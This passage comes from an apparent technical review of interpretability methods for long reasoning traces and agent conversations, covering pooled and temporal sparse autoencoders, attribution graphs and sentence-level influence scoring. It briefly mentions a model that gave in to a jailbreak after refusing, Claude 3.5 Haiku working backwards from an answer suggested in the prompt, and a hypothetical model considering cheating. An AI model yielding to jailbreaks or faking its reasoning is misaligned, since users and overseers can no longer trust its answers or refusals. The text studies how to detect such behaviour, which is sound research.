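The turn-averaged SAE came first in all three coverage tests but was well behind the per-token SAE at identifying the text, as the cooking example would predict. Pooling by maximum picks out rare, specific features, which are the best clues to which of ten texts is the right one. Averaging removes those features and leaves room for general properties.

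The 87.9 percent win rate is an average over four alternatives, including the nested lists, which were easy to beat. The turn-averaged features' 79.7 percent win rate against per-token features pooled by maximum is a fairer measure of their advantage.

The result also depends on how the researchers prompt the judge. Researchers often write the first few words of the judge's reply, known as prefilling, to get answers in a fixed format. Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-averaged list 49.1 percent of the time with prefilling, no better than chance, and 83.1 percent without it, slightly less than in the main results. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed the opposite pattern, choosing that list 82.7 percent of the time with prefilling and 62.7 percent without. Der and colleagues conclude that Sonnet is unreliable at this task when prefilled. Three of the four set-ups favour the turn-averaged features,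 but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The descriptions are another possible source of bias. Claude described turn-averaged features from whole replies, and per-token features from replies with the most active tokens marked. Descriptions written from whole replies probably sound more like summaries of a reply, even if the features are no better. The similarity test has no judge, but it uses the same descriptions, so it could share this bias.

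### Examples, long documents and personas

Der and colleagues browsed 316,000 held-out replies and picked examples that showed the contrast clearly. For the reply that wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the turn-averaged list included the feature "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The per-token list had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake. The nested SAE also detected the mistake.

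This example leaves open whether the feature responds to the error or to the type of puzzle. If the chatbots in the training data usually got these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle would get the same description. Running the correct answer, 88, through the SAE would help distinguish the two explanations.

For an outline of a blog post on car safety, the turn-averaged features covered the outline format, cars and regulation. The per-token features also covered the format, but the rest had general business descriptions, apart from one for the word "design". The nested SAE's features covered the format and safety but not cars.

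The same SAEs also worked on documents about 150 times longer than the average training example. Der and colleagues treated an investment report of 26,920 tokens and a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens, about drawing grass in real time, as one span each. On the report, the turn-averaged features identified macroeconomics, shares and funds, while the per-token features missed macroeconomics. On the paper, the per-token features missed computer graphics.

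These documents are nearly three times as long as the trace in the running example, so length alone does not stop the method from working. But the researchers chose the two from about 50, and each stays on one subject. A reasoning trace may switch from algebra to geometry partway through. A single average would show that both were present but not which came first or which led to the answer.

Safety researchers often look for traits such as malice or flattery. Der and colleagues had the model answer questions under instructions that encouraged or suppressed a trait, and ranked features by how much more active they were under the encouraging instructions. Both kinds of SAE yielded relevant features for malice and flattery. But for making up facts, the top turn-averaged feature was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is nearly the opposite. Averaging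 had no clear advantage in this experiment.

### Sentences in reasoning traces

For reasoning traces, averaging over a sentence is more useful than averaging over a turn, which can be 10,000 tokens long. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* describes SAEs that sort sentences by the kind of reasoning step they contain. The researchers had nine reasoning models answer 12,102 questions, split the traces at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and averaged the activations in each sentence.

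Their dictionaries had 5 to 50 features instead of tens of thousands, so each feature had to cover a broad category. The SAE kept only three features per sentence (k = 3). A language model named each category from 200 sentences, producing titles such as "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results". Category quality scores improved little beyond 10 to 20 features, and the researchers chose dictionaries of 5 to 15 features for their later experiments.

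The categories were stable across training runs. When the researchers trained a 15-feature SAE five times from different random starting points, an average of 93.3 percent of the features matched between pairs of runs, compared with about 30 percent in earlier work on large SAEs. The researchers also had a person name the 15 categories without seeing the titles a language model had given them. Eight of the person's names matched the titles fully and six matched partly. Where they differed, the person had usually described the subject of the sentences and the language model had described the type of reasoning.

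The categories also affected behaviour. For each one, the researchers learned a steering vector, a direction they add to a model's activations to produce that kind of step. They let an ordinary model write the answer and used the SAE on the reasoning model's activations to decide which vector to add, and when. This closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the ordinary model and the reasoning model for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for models trained to imitate another model's traces. Choosing the category at random reduced the figure from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two models they tested, so the categories carried information about what to do next.

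In this experiment the researchers applied an SAE trained on sentence averages to single tokens, the same mismatch that gave Der and colleagues an error of 1.8. The mismatch probably did less harm here because the researchers needed only the most active of a few categories, not an accurate reconstruction.

For the trace in the running example, a dictionary like this would give each of the 400 sentences three labels at one layer. An analyst could read through the labels in minutes and see where the model set up the problem, calculated or checked its work, but not what it was calculating. The questions came from many subjects, but the researchers note that their categories lean towards mathematics, so a trace about law or medicine may need a new dictionary.

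Longer chunks give less detail. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, divided traces in ten languages into chunks of up to 400 words, or about 600 tokens, and looked for SAE features associated with correct answers. They ran the SAEs on a vector for each chunk from LaBSE, a separate model that converts text in many languages into vectors. The features therefore do not show what the reasoning model represented, since the SAEs were not run on its activations.

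Each chunk also took the label of its whole trace, correct or incorrect. A chunk of sound reasoning is therefore labeled incorrect if the model makes a mistake later. Features found this way may help predict whether a trace succeeds, but they cannot show where it went wrong.

An SAE can also describe a sentence without averaging. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), an encoder reads a reasoning step and everything before it and produces one sparse vector, from which a decoder reconstructs the step. The decoder can also use the earlier text, so the vector only needs to hold what the step adds. This could preserve a brief but important change that an average would dilute. The method takes more computation, because the encoder would process an average of 5,000 tokens of context for each of the 400 sentences, or 2 million tokens, unless it reused its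 computation for the text they share.

### Features that change slowly

Some methods keep a value for every token but train features to change slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20 percent of a dictionary for high-level features and added a loss that compares neighbouring tokens. For the high-level values z_t at token t, its main part is

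−log [ exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j))) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors and j runs over all the texts in the training batch. The loss is small if a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those of other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, features could reach a low loss by never changing at all.

The Temporal SAE explained 75 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, about the same as standard SAEs. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, different features became active in each one, with clear changes at the boundaries. A few stayed active into the next text, possibly because the model itself still carried information from the earlier one.

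The choice of tokens to compare affects what the features capture. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the previous 25, the features became more useful for identifying which question a token came from and less useful for identifying its part of speech. Methods other than averaging can therefore also gain context and lose local detail.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how slowly each feature should change. Each feature has a state h_t that combines its previous state with its activation a_t on the current token:

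h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states, about as well as standard SAEs do. A feature with λ near 0 follows the current token, and one with λ near 1 holds a running average over many tokens. Most features ended up with a low λ and a few with a high one, which suggests that no single span length suits every feature.

The two studies had different results on how reliably Temporal SAEs produce slow features. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level features changed more slowly than the rest (0.09 against 0.17 on their measure). When Luo and colleagues trained a Temporal SAE on the same model, the high-level features changed faster than the rest (0.18 against 0.11). On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features changed more slowly in both studies.

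Slow features can carry information about an event after it has passed. Luo and colleagues ran transcripts of AI agents through Gemma-2-2B. Some transcripts contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a document or tool result. They trained a simple classifier on the last token of the untrusted text and tested it up to 350 tokens later. With standard SAE features, the classifier worked well at first, but its accuracy fell towards chance. The slowest 1 percent of the persistent features kept a clearer signal.

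Luo and colleagues cap λ at 0.999, so a state that receives no new activation halves about every 690 tokens. It falls below 1 percent of its original value after 5,000 tokens, which is only half the length of a 10,000-token trace. A slow feature could only preserve an early event for longer if the model kept reactivating the feature.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, separate slow and fast information explicitly. Their method uses earlier tokens to predict part of each activation and encodes the rest, the novel part, with a sparse dictionary. To see what each kind of code captures, they divided the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing halves and measured how similar the codes were to each:

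| Codes | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAE features mostly reflect fast changes, so much of the slowly changing information is missing before pooling. This helps explain why pooled features describe the topic poorly.

The predictable codes could also help an analyst divide a trace. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear event boundaries, the codes were much more similar within an event than between events. A drop in similarity could therefore mark the end of a span, which might follow the reasoning better than punctuation does. But the codes are not sparse, so they do not provide a short list of features to read. They also need an attention module with about a billion parameters, by Luo and colleagues' count, while a Persistent SAE needs one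 extra number per feature.

These methods still produce values for every token, so they don't reduce the amount of data by themselves. But they let an analyst read a slow feature once per sentence and miss very little.

### Chunks and slow features compared

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared averaging against standard and Temporal SAEs, using the same model, training text, dictionary size and k. They divided ordinary text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE, Mean-Chunk, learned to reconstruct a chunk's average activation. Another, Cross-Chunk, learned to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, so its training does little to preserve details that occur in only one of the two chunks.

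Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and checked how many represented a concept that a simple rule about wording could not explain. The share was 34.8 percent for Mean-Chunk and 17.2 percent for a standard SAE, so averaging roughly doubled it. About two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed the test.

The researchers also tested whether the features respond to reasoning or only to the words that often accompany it. For example, a person who finds a road blocked and goes back to try another is backtracking even if the text never says "wait", while a request to wait at the entrance uses the word without any backtracking. After the researchers removed such cue words from passages, Mean-Chunk still detected 66 percent of the backtracking, while the standard and Temporal SAEs detected less than 5 percent. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected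 the most reasoning.

This is useful for long traces, but Wang and colleagues processed each chunk separately, without the text before it. A sentence in a trace may count as backtracking only because of something 3,000 tokens earlier, and their test does not cover that case.

Cross-Chunk was better than the Temporal SAE at connecting passages on the same subject. The task was to find a chunk's neighbour among many candidates when the two had almost no words in common. The neighbour was among the top five 77.0 percent of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE. An analyst could use a dictionary like this to find places where a trace returns to an earlier idea in different words.

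### Brief events in a sentence and in a whole trace

Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on five tokens and 0 everywhere else, as it might if the model briefly considered cheating. A background feature, such as one for mathematics, has a value of 0.5 on every token. The table compares their averages over a 25-token sentence and the whole 10,000-token trace to show how much span length matters.

| Pooling | Brief, sentence | Background, sentence | Brief, trace | Background, trace |
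|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The brief feature's mean is four times the background feature's over the sentence, but one hundredth of the background feature's over the trace. The brief feature would almost certainly drop out of a list of the top 128 for the trace. Summing does not help, because it ranks the features in the same order as the mean.

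The maximum still shows the brief feature at full strength, but it doesn't distinguish a brief activation from one that lasts 5,000 tokens. It also becomes less selective as the text gets longer. Features in the running example are active on an average of 39 tokens in the trace, so many of them will reach a high value somewhere by chance and compete for the 128 places.

Averaging the activations before encoding can reduce a brief feature's value more than mean pooling does, because the average includes negative raw values. If the brief feature has a raw value of −1 on all the other tokens, its average raw value is 1.2 over the sentence and about −1 over the trace, so it would be inactive for the trace.

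These numbers suggest a way to choose the length of a span. If a feature has the value v on m tokens and needs a mean of at least θ to make the list, the span can have at most

n = m × v / θ

tokens. With v = 10 and θ = 0.5, an event that lasts five tokens survives in spans of up to 100 tokens, but an event on a single token survives only up to 20, less than an average sentence. The rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned on a single line break is a case of this kind.

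Averaging works well for identifying a passage's topic, style and kind of reasoning step, because these properties affect many tokens, but it is poorly suited to finding a short event, an exact number or the point at which something happened. It also loses the order within a span, so a sentence that proposes an answer and then rejects it could have nearly the same average as one that rejects the answer and then accepts it.

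An analyst can recover some of the information lost by averaging by storing each feature's maximum and its position alongside the sentence average. This requires encoding every token but adds only a few bytes per stored feature. When a sentence looks interesting, the analyst can rerun the model on the text and inspect the individual tokens. The analyst is most likely to miss events that are too brief to affect the average and too weak to stand out by their maximum.

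## Tracing influence between sentences and turns

Averaging over spans can shrink both a list of features and an attribution graph. If each node stands for a feature in a whole span, a graph with S spans, L layers and k active features has S × L × k feature nodes, compared with N × L × k for a graph over N single tokens. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, Der and colleagues calculate about 5,000 nodes with four layers, instead of 128,000 for the single-token graph.

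An analyst can also leave out features and measure only how strongly one piece of text influenced another. This requires no dictionary and gives a much smaller graph, but its nodes are pieces of text rather than concepts.

### The edge between two spans

Der and colleagues give the edge from feature A in span T_A to feature B in span T_B, at a later layer, the weight

W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) × Σ_t a_A(t) × (d_A · g_t), summed over the tokens t in T_A

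where |T_A| is the number of tokens in the source span, a_A(t) is the activation of A at token t, and d_A is A's direction, scaled to length one. The vector g_t measures how much B's average raw value over its span changes when the residual stream changes at token t:

g_t = (1/|T_B|) × Σ_s J(t→s)ᵀ d_B, summed over the tokens s in T_B

Here J(t→s) is the matrix of derivatives from token t at the source layer to token s at the target layer.

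Averaging over the target span saves most of the computation because one backward pass from the average covers every token in the span. The software therefore needs one pass per feature per span instead of one per feature per token.

Averaging over the source span prevents a long turn from getting large weights merely because it has many tokens. The weight therefore measures influence per token, which can differ a lot from total influence. If a sentence of 4 tokens and a sentence of 40 tokens each add 0.8 to B's average raw value, their edges to B have weights of 0.2 and 0.02. To compare the total effects of two spans, an analyst has to multiply each weight by the number of tokens in its source.

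Opposite effects can also cancel. If A promotes B at one token of a paragraph and suppresses B equally at another, the edge from A to B has zero weight, although both effects may matter to the explanation.

The activation a_A(t) depends on the dictionary. An SAE trained on averaged turns gives a feature one value for the whole turn. A per-token or nested SAE gives it a separate value at each token, so only the tokens where the feature is active contribute to the edge.

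### Graph sizes for a 10,000-token trace

The table applies this method to the running example. The count of possible edges includes every pair of features in which the source is at an earlier layer and in the same or an earlier span. The time covers one backward pass per feature node. Each pass takes about 0.3 seconds, the same as a forward pass over the whole trace.

| Spans | Layers | Feature nodes | Possible edges | Time on one H100, upper limit |
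|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 28 | 35.8 million | 310 trillion | 126 days |
| 400 sentences | 28 | 1.4 million | 500 billion | 5 days |
| 400 sentences | 4 | 205,000 | 7.9 billion | 17 hours |
| 20 segments | 4 | 10,240 | 21 million | 52 minutes |

Averaging over sentences removes 96 percent of the nodes but leaves 1.4 million. The analyst also needs longer spans and fewer layers to get a manageable graph.

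Both changes remove information. Averaging over a 500-token segment would probably hide the brief event from the earlier example, in which a feature has a value of 10 on five tokens. Its mean over the segment is 0.1, well below the 0.5 of a steady background feature. Using only four layers hides any intermediate step that the model computes between two of them.

The graph of 20 segments is about the same size as a token-level graph limited to 7,500 nodes. The limited graph keeps a few features at their exact positions and drops the rest. Averaging covers the whole trace in little detail, so it suits an analyst who doesn't yet know which part of the trace to examine.

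### A graph of a 14-turn conversation

Der and colleagues tried the method on a conversation in which the model refused a user's requests, then gave in, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Nearly every possible edge was present, since four layers, 14 turns and 128 features per turn allow about 10.3 million edges between features.

Pruning with the usual thresholds left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The node count is close to the 1,182 features in Birardi and Paulo's graph for the short Dallas prompt, so a person could probably read the graph of the whole conversation in hours.

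The researchers started from the final output and followed the strongest edges back by hand. A feature for repetitive text at layer 21 led to one for "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules" at layer 16. From there, the path ran to features in earlier turns for nuclear weapons at layer 11 and safety disclaimers at layer 6. When they combined per-token features over each turn, the path led instead to features for chemical names and the JSON data format, which do not explain the repetition.

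This result shows that a graph can connect events many turns apart. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak attempt caused the repetition, because the researchers assembled the path by hand for a single conversation. A direct test would be to switch off the jailbreak feature and check whether the repetition stops.

The graph also required dictionaries that worked on both user and assistant turns. SAEs trained only on assistant turns had errors 1.5 to 3 times as large on user turns as on assistant turns. Training on both reduced the error on user turns by 53 to 63 percent. An analyst who wants to trace a reasoning step back to the prompt should likewise check that the dictionary works on both the reasoning and the prompt.

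### Testing the edges

In a more controlled test, Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and asked eight questions that each matched one paragraph. They measured what share of the system prompt's influence on the output came from the matching paragraph, and compared it with the share for a neutral request.

With turn-averaged features, the share rose for all eight questions, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the share for the paragraph about showing each step of a calculation rose from 6.2 to 7.0 percent. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been a 1 in 256 chance of all eight rising, so the increases probably reflect a real effect.

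The shifts are still too small to identify the paragraph from one graph. The paragraph that gave the assistant its name already had 20.2 percent of the influence under the neutral request, almost three times the calculation paragraph's share in the multiplication question. An analyst would need a neutral comparison for every question, but a long reasoning trace has no obvious neutral version. Per-token and nested features gave almost the same shifts, so the only advantage of averaging in this test was the smaller graph.

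The researchers also tested individual edges by intervention. They added a feature's direction to the residual stream at every token in the source turn, then measured how much the target feature's raw value changed. They did this for the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations, with three kinds of SAE, making 36,000 interventions. The effect had the same sign as the edge almost every time, and in at least 95 percent of cases in every graph.

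Edge weights matched the sizes of the measured effects less well. The two correlated for all three kinds of SAE, but least for the turn-averaged one, and the correlations weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six. Der and colleagues suggest that longer texts have more indirect, non-linear effects, which edge weights leave out. A trace with 400 sentences is far outside the range they tested.

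Part of the mismatch may come from the test. The intervention adds a vector of the same norm for every feature, but the edge weight also depends on how active the feature was and is divided by the length of the turn. Even in a perfectly linear model, the measured effects and edge weights would not be exactly proportional across features and turns. Comparing the measured effects with weights adjusted for activation and turn length would separate this problem from real errors in the edges.

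Der and colleagues also computed the graphs' completeness and replacement scores. At every conversation length, the nested SAE scored highest, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE. Training some features on turn averages helped, but training all of them that way lost information that the later layers needed.

Both scores rose with conversation length, but the edges became less accurate. The edge weights can therefore be wrong even when a long text has a high completeness score. The researchers suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may account for less of the influence, but they tested neither explanation.

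The nested SAE looks like the best choice for building such a graph. It had the highest scores and the strongest linear correlation with the interventions, though its features describe a turn less completely than turn-averaged features do.

### Influence between sentences

Methods that don't use features score each earlier piece of text by its influence on an output. A simple one is to remove a sentence and measure how much the probability of the output falls.

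These methods have trouble with reasoning traces because the answer depends most directly on the reasoning just before it. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined one example with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. The reasoning received about 80 percent of the total score, and more than 90 percent as it grew longer. The top-scoring tenth of tokens included 26 percent of the relevant prompt tokens when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10 percent when it reasoned first, which is no better than a random ranking.

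Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score every generated sentence against all the text before it. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and divides each sentence's scores by their sum, which gives a matrix of direct influences. It then adds up the influence along all paths between sentences, with the same series that Ameisen and colleagues use for features.

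Suppose an answer draws 10 percent of its influence directly from prompt sentence P1 and 90 percent from a reasoning sentence. The reasoning sentence draws 30 percent from P1 and 70 percent from P2. A direct score gives P2 nothing, but CAGE gives it 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. P1 gets the other 37 percent.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured what fraction of the relevant sentences received a score within 50 percent of an equal share. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40 percent. The highest coverage was 0.64, so even in the best case more than a third of the relevant sentences got too much or too little credit.

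Another test measured how the probability of the original output changed as prompt sentences were deleted in order of their scores. If the scores are right, the probability should fall quickly. CAGE did better than direct scoring in all 120 comparisons, typically by 11 to 16 percent.

CAGE would need little compute for the running example. Removing one sentence and running the model once over the rest of the trace gives that sentence's effect on every later sentence. Filling the matrix would take about 400 runs, or about two minutes on an H100 at roughly 0.3 seconds per run. The matrix would have about 80,000 entries, small enough for any computer.

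The scores have two weaknesses that matter in reasoning traces. If the model states a result five times, removing one copy may have little effect because the other four remain. Setting negative scores to zero also hides passages that made the output less likely, such as an argument for a different answer. Walker and Ewetz found that when they kept the negative scores, the totals could grow very large and change sign from step to step.

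### FlashTrace

Most methods that score single tokens handle one target token at a time, so explaining a target of M tokens takes M runs. Pan and colleagues developed FlashTrace to score a whole target span in a single pass.

FlashTrace follows vectors through the model's layers. In one attention head, source token j contributes α_ij v_j to target token i, where α_ij is how strongly i attends to j and v_j is the information from j. The vector v_j is the same for every target, so its total contribution to a span S is

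F(j→S) = v_j × Σ_i α_ij, summed over the tokens i in S

The software adds up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and handles the long vector v_j only once. It then compares the contribution z with the span's combined vector y:

score = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is high if removing the contribution would make the combined vector much smaller. Pan and colleagues stress that the score measures how much information passes from one token to another, which may differ from its causal effect.

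To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace first scores all the text against the final answer. It then makes the reasoning tokens the new target, weighted by their scores, and runs again. If ρ₀ is the share of the first score that went to the reasoning, the final score for the prompt is

w = w₀ + ρ₀ w₁

where w₀ and w₁ are the prompt's scores from the two passes. More passes add further terms, each with a smaller weight.

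With two passes, much of the influence may never reach the prompt. If the reasoning takes 90 percent of the score both times, the prompt gets 10 percent from the first pass and 9 percent from the second. The other 81 percent stays in the reasoning. The ranking of prompt tokens can still be right, but their scores do not account for the whole answer. CAGE instead follows every path back until all the influence reaches the prompt.

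FlashTrace is fast on long targets. With a 100-token prompt and 5,000 generated tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest baseline took more than 38 minutes, over 130 times as long. The advantage nearly disappears when the target is short and the prompt is long. On questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and the same baseline took 12.7. Another method took 2.6 seconds but gave less accurate scores.

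Memory could be a problem at 10,000 tokens because the software stores the attention patterns for every layer by default, which takes 78 GB in the running example. In a test with 2,048 tokens, recomputing them when needed reduced memory from 35 to 13 GiB but took 42 percent longer.

Pan and colleagues tested the scores on tasks where the relevant evidence was known. In one task, the model had to follow a value through a chain of variables scattered among irrelevant text. FlashTrace ranked 51 to 76 percent of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 17 to 25 percent for the best baseline. But when the model had to retrieve eight separate facts, FlashTrace ranked only 7.5 percent of the relevant tokens that high, below the 10 percent expected from a random ranking, and every other method failed at this task too.

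The evidence for the second pass is weaker. It made almost no difference in Pan and colleagues' own comparison on multi-step questions, although they say it significantly improves the scores. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the result was 0.127 without the second pass and 0.128 with it. In a version of the test that also checks the size of the scores, the result improved only slightly, from 0.209 to 0.205. More passes did not help. FlashTrace's advantage on these questions therefore seems to come mainly from scoring the whole answer together.

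The accuracy tests used contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, so they do not show how well the method works on a 10,000-token trace. Pan and colleagues also found that the method works less well when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that it can score formatting and connecting words too highly. They recommend treating the scores in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

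### Tracing a claim through a conversation

AI agents often work over many turns, with tool calls in between. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) presents a method for tracing a claim back through such a conversation. The method scores all earlier turns against the claim and keeps up to three. It then repeats the process for each selected turn the model wrote, up to eight steps back. The search stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool result, it goes to the turn in which the model made the call.

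In one example, an airline agent told a customer that travel insurance would give a full refund. Direct scoring attributed this claim to the previous turn, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance. Tokengeist traced it to an earlier decision about eligibility, then to the customer's stated health problem and a booking record that listed the insurance. It also found the turn where the customer gave the user ID needed to look up that record.

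Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. In the longer conversations, which averaged 27 turns, direct scoring with the two best methods found 18 percent of the original sources on average, while Tokengeist found 87 percent. With these methods, Tokengeist took just over a second per claim on one GPU because most paths ended after a few steps, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of steps.

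Language models wrote the test's reference answers, and people checked or decided only some of them. GPT-4.1 also wrote the longer conversations, while other models supplied the scores. The results therefore show how well Tokengeist finds the text a claim could have come from, which may not be the text GPT-4.1 used. Repeating the search also helped when the scores came only from similarity of meaning, without any information from inside a model. However, Tang and colleagues found the same advantage when each model scored conversations it had written itself.

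The method does not apply directly to a single reasoning trace, because its nodes are whole turns and a trace of 10,000 tokens may be only one turn. Tang and colleagues leave tracing within a turn to future work. For now, Tokengeist suits a long agent transcript with many tool calls, while CAGE or FlashTrace suits an uninterrupted trace.

### Text and concepts

| Method | What the nodes are | How far it follows influence |
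|---|---|---|
| Turn-level feature graph | Features in each span and layer | Along all paths in the graph |
| CAGE | Sentences | Back to the prompt |
| FlashTrace | Tokens, with the answer or reasoning as one target | One step through the reasoning by default |
| Tokengeist | Turns | Up to eight steps by default |

The text methods can identify which sentence or turn mattered, often within seconds or minutes, which helps an analyst decide where to build a feature graph. They do not show which concepts the model derived from that text. In the 14-turn conversation, a text method might have found that an early message about nuclear weapons influenced the final output. The feature graph also suggested that the model had detected a jailbreak attempt, a concept that need not appear in the text, but this evidence is only as reliable as the feature's label.

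In the problem with the cosine of 23,423, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer suggested in the prompt. A text method could show that the suggestion influenced the calculation, but it would also do so if the model had calculated honestly and then compared its result with the suggestion. A feature graph can distinguish these cases if it contains the intermediate value and shows where that value came from. Averaging features over the whole calculation could lose the value, so the analyst would need the features at the token where the model wrote it.

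## Analysing only selected positions

An analyst who needs the features at only one token of a 10,000-token output can ignore the rest, but first has to know which token to look at. Choosing positions well can cut the number of graphs and the hours of reading by a factor of 20 or more. It saves little time on encoding, which is already fast. Every rule for choosing positions also makes some events easier to find than others.

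### What skipping positions saves

The table compares the full running example with an analysis of 500 positions, one in 20.

| | All 10,000 positions | 500 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on one H100 | 0.34 s | 0.34 s |
| Encoding | 0.13 s | 0.007 s |
| Active features | 35.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Storage | 143 MB | 7 MB |
| Graphs, one per position | 10,000 | 500 |
| Reading, at two hours per graph | 20,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

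The forward pass up to a selected position takes just as long, because the model has to process the first 8,999 tokens to get the right activation at token 9,000. The pass can stop after the last selected position, but that saves no time if the analyst wants to examine the final answer.

Total GPU time therefore falls by only a quarter. Anyone who already has a dictionary may as well encode the whole trace and search it automatically for known features. Selecting positions is worthwhile for work that takes much longer per position, such as building graphs, reading them, or generating text descriptions of activations.

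### The chance of missing an event

Suppose the model considers cheating for 20 tokens somewhere in the trace, and the analyst examines n positions drawn at random. Each draw misses the event with a probability of 1 − 20/10,000, so the chance that all of them miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − 20/10,000)ⁿ

If an event spans 20 consecutive tokens of a 10,000-token output, an analyst who draws 200 positions at random has a 67 percent chance of missing it. A 95 percent chance of finding it takes about 1,500 draws, or 1,400 if the analyst never draws the same position twice. Taking every 20th token guarantees finding it with only 500 positions, because any run of 20 tokens contains one of them.

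This assumes that the relevant feature is active on every token of the event. Many features are active on only a few tokens of a passage, so sampling is much more likely to miss them. The table also assumes sampling without replacement.

| Active tokens within the event | Missed by 200 random positions | Random positions for a 95% chance | Missed by every 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 1,400 | 0% |
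| 5 | 90% | 4,500 | 75% |
| 1 | 98% | 9,500 | 95% |

Closer spacing helps, but how much depends on where the active tokens fall. If the five active tokens are consecutive, sampling every fifth token always catches one. If each of the 20 tokens instead has an independent one-in-four chance of activating the feature, the feature is inactive at all four sampled positions in the event 32 percent of the time.

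Random positions are better for measuring how common something is. If a feature is active on 10 percent of tokens, 200 random positions will usually give an estimate between 6 and 14 percent. But if the feature is active at none of the 200, the analyst can only conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that it is active on fewer than about 150 tokens in the trace.

### Resampling from each sentence

An analyst can look for the sentences that changed the outcome instead of sampling blindly. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this by having a model continue its reasoning many times from each point in a trace. The study used 20 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, covering ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time.

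For each sentence S, they compared 100 continuations that start just after S with 100 that start just before it, where the model writes another sentence T instead. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place, and p(A′) is the distribution with T. The KL divergence, D_KL, is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The condition on T excludes continuations in which T means much the same as S.

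The continuations that start after one sentence can be reused as the ones that start before the next, so each sentence needs only about 100 new ones. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so each trace needs about 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is as long as the rest of the original trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens per trace.

The running example has 400 sentences, so it needs 40,000 continuations averaging 5,000 tokens, or 200 million tokens in all. An H100 would take at least 1.7 hours to generate them. The real time is probably several times longer, because the GPU also has to read the stored context of every continuation from memory.

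Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the answer. In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits and would have reached 20, which is wrong because the leading digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations with the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

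An older method that uses less compute stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This forced-answer method missed the importance of sentence 13, because by then the model had chosen a better approach but had not yet done the calculation. Across the 20 traces, it ranked calculations as the most important kind of sentence.

Resampling gives an unreliable estimate of a sentence's importance when the model nearly always writes the same thing at that point, because few continuations contain a different sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a sentence removed at one position can also reappear later, so removing it once understates its importance. The paper proposes measuring the effect of keeping the sentence's content out of the entire trace, which takes repeated interventions.

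### How many sentences matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, applied a similar method to many more traces, with 50 continuations per step. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, about 2 percent of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and fewer were with it on.

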